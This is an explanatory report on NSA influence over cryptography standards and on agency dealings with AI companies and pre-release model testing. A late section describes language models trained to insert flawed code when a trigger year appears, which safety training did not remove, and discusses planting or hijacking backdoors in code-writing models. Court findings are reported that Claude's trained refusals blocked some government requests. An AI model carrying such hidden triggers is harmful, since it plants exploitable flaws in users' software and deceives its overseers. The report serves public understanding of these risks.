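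The NSF kept funding the work, but Adleman's grant required him to report results that might need classifying and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts, and saw no need to wait for a reply. The two sides negotiated milder terms.

According to The Encryption Compendium, the NSA had asked Congress for a law limiting publication but did not get one. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because the members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a trial of voluntary review instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal,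 and the agency would promptly return it with any requested changes and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors did not have to submit papers or make the requested changes. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review.

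By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. That is a good record, but it covers only papers whose authors were willing to consult the agency. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would reach a journal without review, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law journal article from the period, already judged that the system had failed. An informal agreement can hold among a few dozen researchers who all know one another, but the field had outgrown it, with hundreds of researchers in many countries. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but somebody gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

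### Product mandates and export control

In 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public strong encryption to which the government would hold a key. The Clipper chip used Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, which allows nearly 17 million times as many keys as DES. Before two people could talk securely on Clipper phones, each phone's chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that this field contained the key for that conversation, encrypted with a key unique to the chip. The New York Times (1994) reported that two government agencies would each hold part of the chip's key, and that police with a warrant could ask both for their parts.

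In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how users could get around the standard's provision for police access. The receiving chip would not work unless the access field looked genuine, but it tested this with a 16-bit checksum. A user could generate random fields and test them on their own chip until one passed. With 65,536 possible checksums, this took around 40 minutes on average. The conversation would then be strongly encrypted, but the field would contain nothing police could use.

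NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic goal, and that private buyers were free not to use it. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had helped evaluate Clipper for the government, did not think the flaw undermined the scheme. She was right in that Blaze's trick did not expose any user's calls and would have taken a criminal some effort to use. But it gave opponents proof that experts working in secret had missed a flaw an outsider could find.

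Clipper would probably have failed anyway. Hardly anyone outside government bought it, since foreign customers had no reason to want a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. It was the most open of the methods but also the least successful, and the government gave up on the chip within about three years.

Export control lasted longer. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. For most of the 1990s, they could easily export only products with keys of about 40 bits. DES has 65,536 times as many possible keys as a 40-bit cipher. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions, so they sold the weak one at home too. The rules also covered technical information. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials applied them even to open scientific meetings inside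 the United States, on the theory that disclosing information to a foreigner in the audience was a form of export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged this in court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department had told him he would need an arms dealer's licence. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999, but the court then withdrew that opinion to hear the case again. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2003. An AI developer who wanted to publish weights against the government's wishes could cite the case to argue that code is speech, but no court would have to follow it.

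The government relaxed its export controls partly because of the courts, but also because internet commerce needed strong encryption and foreign companies were willing to sell it. The controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption for perhaps a decade, and the weak codes outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys from the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

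### Dual_EC_DRBG: a secret inside a public formula

After Clipper failed, the NSA turned to a method that did not require buyers' consent. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) is the fullest technical account of it. Bernstein, the first author, also fought the export rules.

Encryption needs random numbers. A computer gathers a little true randomness, then uses a formula called a pseudorandom number generator to turn it into as many numbers as it needs. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, which it updates with each output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output. When two computers start a secure connection, they send each other some outputs openly, while other outputs become the keys that protect the connection.

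Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a generator that NIST standardised in 2006. It uses points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which a computer can "multiply" a point by a whole number to reach another point. Multiplying is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The standard specifies two points, P and Q, which everybody can see. Suppose that whoever chose them also knows a secret number *d* such that P = *d*Q. The attack then goes as follows:

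1. The generator's state is a secret number *s*. It multiplies Q by *s*, takes the x-coordinate of the resulting point, drops the first 16 bits and releases the rest as its output.
2. It multiplies P by the same *s*. The x-coordinate of that point becomes its next state.
3. An eavesdropper sees the output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. For the right one, the curve's equation gives back the whole point *s*Q, apart from a plus or minus sign that makes no difference.
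4. The eavesdropper multiplies this point by *d*. Since *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, the result is the point that the generator used in step 2.
5. Its x-coordinate is the generator's next state, so the eavesdropper can now calculate all the outputs that follow, including the keys.

An example with ordinary numbers shows why this works. Let Q be 5 and *d* be 3, so that P is 3 × 5 = 15. If the state is 7, the output is 7 × 5 = 35 and the next state is 7 × 15 = 105. Someone who sees the output and knows *d* can find the next state by multiplying 35 by 3. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find *d* by dividing 15 by 5, but nobody knows a practical way to do that division on the curve. Only someone who chose *d* first and used it to construct the points would know it.

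In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer working on the standard, where the point Q in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker needs. He added that Q could have been generated another way, but that the NSA had blocked this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The agency later told the standards group that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST let users create their own points but recommended against it, and products that used their own points could not get the government's security certification.

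The NSA also got the Dual EC generator into an international standard. In 2003 the standards body ISO had its own nearly finished draft, which 19 of the 24 voting countries approved. The United States objected to the entire document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, and ISO adopted the generator in 2005.

Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive side, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. But that doesn't explain why the agency stopped Johnson from talking about safer points. In 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Nobody has published *d*, so the case against the agency remains circumstantial, though very strong.

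Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, announced in August 2007, about a year after NIST published the standard, that it might contain a backdoor. To measure how practical the attack was, a team including Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen replaced P and Q in real software with points whose *d* they knew. On a cluster of 16 processors, they broke connections made with one of RSA Security's products in under three seconds and those made with Microsoft's in between one and about three hours.

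### Paying for adoption, and the Juniper case

A flawed random number generator helps an agency only if people use it. RSA Security, which had led the campaign against the Clipper chip in the 1990s, made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other firms built into their products. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, cited two unnamed sources who said that RSA had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual EC the default. That was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year.

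RSA "categorically" denied having entered a secret contract to put a known flawed generator in its products, in a statement that GeekWire published. It said it chose the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in the industry. The denial does not rule out that RSA took the money without knowing about the flaw. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled the company by presenting the formula as an advance. RSA's later conduct is harder to excuse, because it kept Dual EC as the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning and stopped only when NIST advised against it in September 2013, as Princeton CITP noted.

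In 2008 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, added Dual EC to devices that encrypt traffic between offices. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) used old versions of the company's software to reconstruct what happened. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and has never explained how it chose that value. A second generator was supposed to disguise the output, but a programming error kept it from running. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with one of their own. For three years, official updates carried the intruders' version to customers, including the US government. The outputs looked as random as before, so no test of them could have revealed the change.

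The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit "nobody but us". The Juniper case is the best evidence that such weaknesses do not stay exclusive. The intruders took over a backdoor that was already there by changing its key. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing unnamed sources, that Juniper had added Dual EC because the Pentagon tied contracts to it, and that investigators suspected hackers linked to China. If that is right, an American agency's weakness may have exposed American officials to the kind of rival it was meant to be used against.

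These deals were part of a larger effort. *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a page from the NSA's secret budget that Snowden leaked, describes a project that worked with American and foreign companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage their commercial products' designs". Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption, influencing standards for public-key technology and making the world's cryptography market easier for the agency to exploit. The project spent $298.6 million in 2011 and had $275.4 million for 2012, and the NSA requested $254.9 million for 2013. It had about 140 civilian staff, and more than four-fifths of the 2013 request was for contract services. The page names none of the companies. Because the page is a budget request, it is better evidence of the agency's aims than of its successes.

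### What worked, and what it cost

Crypto AG produced intelligence for nearly half a century. The short DES key was useful for perhaps 20 years, and export control for somewhat less. Review of research papers hardly lasted a decade, and Clipper never really came into use. The public record doesn't show how long Dual EC was useful, because nobody outside government knows whose messages it let the NSA read.

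Agencies generally gained more by deception than by asking for consent, but the later deceptions damaged the NSA's reputation as an adviser. EFF, which had cracked DES, responded to the RSA story with "We thought we won the Crypto Wars". A White House panel told the government to stop undermining encryption. In 2018 ISO's main cryptography committee rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from several allied countries questioned the agency's motives, although nobody had found a backdoor in either cipher. In 2022 Bernstein sued again, this time for records of the NSA's part in NIST's post-quantum standards. Dual EC has given people a reason to hesitate over those standards, though they may well be sound and the NSA's advice to adopt them quickly may be sincere.

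### How much of this applies to AI?

Wallerstein doubted that the review system would work in other sciences. In 1982, cryptography had a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, few of the papers caused problems, and the NSA, which reviewed them, was expert in the subject. AI research produces far too many papers to review this way, and an NSA reviewer might not recognise a dangerous one.

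But training a frontier model takes so much capital that only a few firms can afford it. An agency that wants to slow or shape the most advanced work can therefore speak to a handful of executives, as the Army did with the telegraph companies in 1945. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received such a request in 2026, to pause some cryptography research. These companies already keep many results secret for commercial reasons and want government contracts, whereas the professors of 1981 had tenure and wanted to publish. Informal restraint, which faded in cryptography, could therefore work better in AI, at least while the leading developers are few and American. A foreign rival that reaches the same result has no reason to withhold it, and export controls on encryption failed for that reason.

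An agency could not secretly buy a leading AI developer, because these firms cost many thousands of times what Crypto AG did and have investors who scrutinise them. Secretly owning a small supplier or a specialised app is more realistic. For example, the FBI secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service for criminals, from 2018 to 2021 and sold more than 12,000 devices. A standard on the model of Dual EC also seems less promising, because AI products don't all need to use an identical formula to work together.

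Hidden changes are the most worrying part of the comparison with AI. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual EC because the formula was short and public, but an AI model consists of billions of numbers that no one can read in that way. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some kinds of machine-learning model, whoever does the training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour.

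Nobody has published evidence that an intelligence agency has done this to a frontier model, and an agency might have practical reasons not to. Developers replace their models every few months, so it would need repeated help from staff who might object or talk. It would also be unnecessary for reading users' conversations, which the company already holds in readable form. An agency would have more reason to do it to models that write other people's software, because one planted behaviour could put exploitable flaws into thousands of products. But as with Juniper, an intruder who could alter the weights might replace the agency's trigger with another, and customers would be even less likely to notice than Juniper's were.

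## What do agencies buy from AI companies, and on whose terms?

When the NSA bought its first computers, it could tell the maker what to build. It now buys AI models that companies designed mainly for other customers, and those companies can attach conditions to the sale.

### From custom machines to commercial models

In 1950 Engineering Research Associates, a Minnesota firm that former Navy code-breakers had helped to found, delivered a computer called Atlas to the Navy's code-breaking unit. The firm later sold a version to the public. In 1962 IBM delivered Harvest, built solely for the NSA, which ran it until 1976. Harvest combined Stretch, IBM's fastest scientific computer, with a special processor for searching long streams of text. The NSA also paid for research into faster circuits and became an early customer for Seymour Cray's supercomputers. Few organisations wanted such machines,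 so the agency had a lot of influence over the companies that made them.

This advantage shrank as businesses and consumers began to buy far more computing than governments did. In 1999 the CIA set up In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that takes small stakes in start-ups whose products intelligence agencies might use. It backed Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth, and Palantir, which analyses data for governments. Such an investor can nudge a product towards an agency's needs, but the start-up still has to please its other customers.

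Next, the agencies began renting computers. The CIA signed a cloud contract with Amazon in 2013, reportedly worth $600 million. In 2021 the NSA chose Amazon for a contract worth up to $10 billion, and chose it again in 2022 after Microsoft protested. Amazon runs separate data centres for classified work, so the agencies could still dictate the security requirements, but they had little control over the technology.

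Frontier models leave agencies with even less control. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), co-written by the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, Vinh Nguyen, says the United States depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". It also calls the country one of the technology's largest customers, but U.S. spending brings less leverage than that suggests. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that less than a year later the company projected revenue of $10.9 billion for a single quarter. At that rate, the full $200 million would be about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue over two years.

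### The Anthropic dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the best account of what went wrong. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

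The department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, attack foreign networks and carry out some kinds of intelligence collection. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The terms allowed most of what a signals intelligence agency does to foreigners. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude Gov, so it had to rely on the department to keep to the contract.

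In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

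Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

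Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and others that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called Anthropic "hostile". The morning after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

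The government's leverage came mainly from its power over Anthropic's other customers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the company told a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The department had agreed to pay it far less than that.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

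In California, Lin considered a law that Congress passed in 2010 because it was worried about foreign sabotage of military computers. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" might subvert a system. An early order in the case, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, restored the situation that existed before 27 February but left the department free to change suppliers. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused the law. The law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

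The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a national security risk. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

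The courts also emphasised different facts about how much control Anthropic kept. Lin found that the company could not change or shut down a deployed model, and that the government had largely abandoned its claim of a backdoor. The Washington majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both points can be true, because a company can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivery even if it cannot change the model afterwards. But the best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

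On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request in a brief, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request.

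Anthropic thus began December with one win and one loss. The loss matters more for now because the 2018 law alone is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems, including those that contractors supply. Officials had already planned to move all classified AI work to other companies' models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

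### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA is part of the department that imposed the ban, but within weeks it reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (April 2026) attributes this to two unnamed sources, one of whom said other parts of the department also used the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

In June the Financial Times reported, again from anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos. Small Wars Journal's summary of that story, *Financial Times* (2026), notes that nobody had confirmed whether the agency was using the model to attack foreign networks. Curry says the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's for weaknesses, and was now exploring offensive uses.

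The court record in California confirms only part of this. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it had briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos and later extended access to "government partners". Amodei also discussed the model with White House officials on 17 April. Lin's order mentions the NSA's use of it, but cites only news reports. The NSA very likely did use the model, because journalists at different outlets heard of it and it fits what Anthropic told the court. The posting of engineers is less certain, since the later accounts all repeat one newspaper's story.

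Small Wars Journal said helping the NSA was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's caution about releasing Mythos. But the help did not clearly break Anthropic's own rules, because the terms the company offered the department in January already allowed offensive hacking. Public accounts don't explain how the NSA's use was lawful under the ban. The agency may have relied on the months allowed for removing Anthropic's products, or on an exemption.

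### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and published parts of it. The contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would keep the models on its own cloud, run its own safety filters and involve security-cleared employees. After criticism, it added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in March that the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies could not use the service without a further change to the contract. The published terms therefore don't show what the NSA may do with OpenAI's models today.

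Less is public about the others. Press reports in February said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems. In April The Information, citing an unnamed source, reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly stated that the models were not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

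Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses even where they were legal, while its rivals mostly accepted the law as the limit. In a memo published by The Information, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". His company had just lost the contract to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI's arrangement may be stronger in one respect, because a company that runs the model on its own cloud can notice or block some misuse, whereas Anthropic had to trust the department to keep its promise.

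### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, while the dispute was in court, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. It replaced a memorandum issued by President Biden. It names no company, but Breaking Defense read it as an invitation to every AI developer except Anthropic, with an exception that could allow Mythos at the NSA.

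Section 4(a) gave agencies 120 days to change their procurement rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. With more than one supplier, an agency can keep working if a company refuses its terms or goes out of business. Having other suppliers helps less when one model is clearly better at a task, which may be why the NSA went on using Mythos.

Section 2(c) covers control after delivery. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend. It also bars anyone from materially modifying the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The concern is reasonable because a cloud provider can withdraw services, as Microsoft did with some of those it provided to Israel's Unit 8200 in 2025. A model that runs on machines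 the government controls easily meets these requirements, and according to Lin's findings Claude Gov already did. A model on the developer's own cloud might not, because the developer could switch it off or change its filters.

It is less clear whether section 2(c) rules out conditions like Anthropic's. A clause that forbids a use arguably gives the company the power to "prevent use", but the wording could refer only to technical interference. The section also doesn't settle what happens when a developer trains a model to refuse some requests before the government buys it.

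Section 2(d) of the memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This ban adds little to existing law, and EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. A citizen who suspected a violation could not sue under the memorandum, because under section 7(c) it creates no enforceable rights. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system, but not who decides what that system may lawfully do.

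Under Section 3(b), officials must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with these policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which normally means paying for work already done. A single disagreement over terms seems insufficient, although the memorandum doesn't define "pattern".

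Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year where they need the company for national security, including for operational needs, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. The agency head must personally report each waiver to two of the President's assistants within 30 days, but the published text does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public. The NSA could depend on an officially unacceptable supplier without outsiders knowing.

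The rest of the memorandum orders shared pools of data and models across agencies, more intelligence collection on foreign AI, secure computing facilities, help for companies in protecting their models, and a revision of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. It also promises a classified annex, so the public text is only part of the policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that officials will turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the second half of Nguyen's article, sees more continuity than change from Biden's policy. But he asks how the United States gains from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

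### Should companies or governments set the limits?

Anthropic defended its ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons partly by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough. A developer usually knows more than its customers about how a model fails, so the military should want to hear this. But it is a better argument for warning the military than for forbidding the use, because the military runs its own tests and already decides which risks to take with other weapons.

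The argument about surveillance is stronger. Amodei told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". In December 2023 the NSA's director confirmed to Senator Wyden that the agency bought records of Americans' internet connections from commercial brokers without a warrant. Such records show which computers communicated but not what they sent. An analyst could spend days using them to piece together one person's habits, whereas a capable model might do it for millions of people. A promise to stay within the law doesn't prevent this if the law already allows the agency to buy the records.

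"Lawful" can also mean lawful under the government's secret interpretation of a statute. For years the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under such an interpretation of the Patriot Act. An appeals court rejected that interpretation in 2015, after Snowden had revealed the programme.

On the other side, voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The Washington majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Companies other than Anthropic could also use the same power for worse ends, for instance by forbidding an agency to investigate the owner's business partners. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to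 its bans, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one. That would be a bad arrangement in an emergency.

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin accepted that the department could buy from someone else. They disagree about whether a company that sells to the government may keep its conditions, and how far the government may go in punishing one that insists on them. A supplier's conditions give it much less power than the "veto" Hegseth complained of, particularly when the supplier can't see whether the customer is obeying them.

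Elected government has the better claim to set these limits, but in the United States it has mostly not done so. Until Congress acts, the limits will come from either a company's contract or the executive's own reading of the law. Nguyen wants Congress to put into law the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the rules on autonomous weapons. That would also relieve companies of a decision they are badly placed to make. A company that refuses alone mostly loses business to its competitors. The Army used much the same pressure on the telegraph company ITT in 1945.

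### People who move between agencies and companies

Paul Nakasone led the NSA until February 2024. That June, nine months after announcing the agency's AI Security Center, he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. OpenAI said he would help it defend against increasingly sophisticated attackers, and few people know more about how foreign services steal secrets. He had also confirmed to Wyden that the NSA bought internet records, so his presence did not reassure people who worried about what the agency might want from OpenAI's users.

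Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, had set a precedent by joining Amazon's board in 2020, the year before the agency chose Amazon for its $10 billion cloud contract. No public evidence shows that he influenced the choice. American law bars retired four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years, but lets them immediately join a supplier's board or advise the company privately.

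These ties give an agency a sympathetic listener at the company and give the company someone who can tell a serious request from a bluff, but they don't guarantee good relations. In 2025 Anthropic appointed an advisory council that included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, but the government blacklisted the company a few months later.

People also move in the other direction. In June 2025 the Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, a lieutenant colonel in its reserve, along with executives from Meta and Palantir. NSPM-11 orders a larger "strategic reserve" of AI experts from outside government whom agencies can call on. If the reports about the NSA are right, Anthropic's engineers there may matter more than any board member, because they could see how the agency uses the company's model even though the company can't read the prompts. But secrecy rules would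 probably stop them from telling their colleagues if the agency broke the company's terms.

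## What part does the NSA play in testing AI models before release?

Besides buying AI models, the NSA helps judge which of them are dangerous. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the agency's director sets the level of hacking ability at which the government asks to examine a model before its release. A civilian office in the Commerce Department has tested unreleased models since 2024, and the order did not make clear how that office and the NSA should divide the work.

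### How the order works

The procedure resembles something Anthropic had already done on its own. In April the company gave an early version of Mythos to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. Section 3 of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the procedure in five steps.

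| Step | What happens | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Officials build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" | No |
| Decision | The NSA Director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber security agency | No |
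| Early enquiry | A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is covered | Yes |
| Access | The developer lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days | Yes |
| Partners | The developer and the government together choose other organisations to receive the model early | Yes |

The order is imprecise about what the director decides. Read strictly, it lets the director choose the threshold, but most readers assume the director also applies it to each model.

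Under the order, the 30 days end on the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The government therefore sees the model before those partners do, and the public may get it later still. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as the kind of organisation that should have access to covered models where appropriate. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer less.

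The order leaves officials and developers to work out the conditions of access, which cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The condition on use probably matters most to developers, because the published text leaves unclear whether the NSA may spy with a model it received for testing.

The order also sets out no procedure for handling a model that proves alarmingly good at hacking. Officials can presumably ask the developer to wait or to add safeguards, but section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

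### Koopman's objection

Christopher Koopman, who runs a technology policy group called the Abundance Institute, objected on the day of the signing that the scheme was less voluntary than it looked. In a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, he wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label". The NSA applies the label using a classified test that the developer can neither see nor contest. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its model's result.

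In its defence, the label has no legal effect of its own. A developer with a covered model does not have to hand it over, delay it or change it. If the developer stays out of the programme, the NSA will usually have nothing to test until the model is on sale. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, instead defended the shorter access period. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. He called the cut to 30 a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

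Sacks was answering people who feared delay, and he had a good point. Officials who oppose slowing AI development fear losing a lead over China that they put at roughly six months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A 90-day wait would have used up half that lead, while 30 days can overlap with the checks a developer makes before release anyway. Trump had cancelled the signing of the earlier draft in May, hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

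Neither reply fully answers Koopman, because a label can matter without any legal penalty. A foreign customer might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA has classed as a serious hacking tool, and another government department might restrict its export because of the label. The developer would have little recourse, since the order creates no rights enforceable in court. This concern is hypothetical so far, as no developer has publicly complained of being harmed by the label.

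### The August framework and open-weight models

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In early August, a White House official said the officials had finished by the deadline and begun discussing the next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 4 August the White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* noted that the exclusion raised questions about how the government would assess the risks of technology it wanted to promote. Cairncross argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation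 and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials set it up. He preferred a flexible arrangement in which companies and the government exchange information and respond to problems quickly.

Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. If testers find a problem in a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can add a filter or switch the model off. The developer can do neither once people have downloaded the weights, so testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The administration may have thought that no American open model was close to the threshold, or that testing would put American developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, who would not take part. Both are reasonable arguments for a light test, but weaker arguments for no test.

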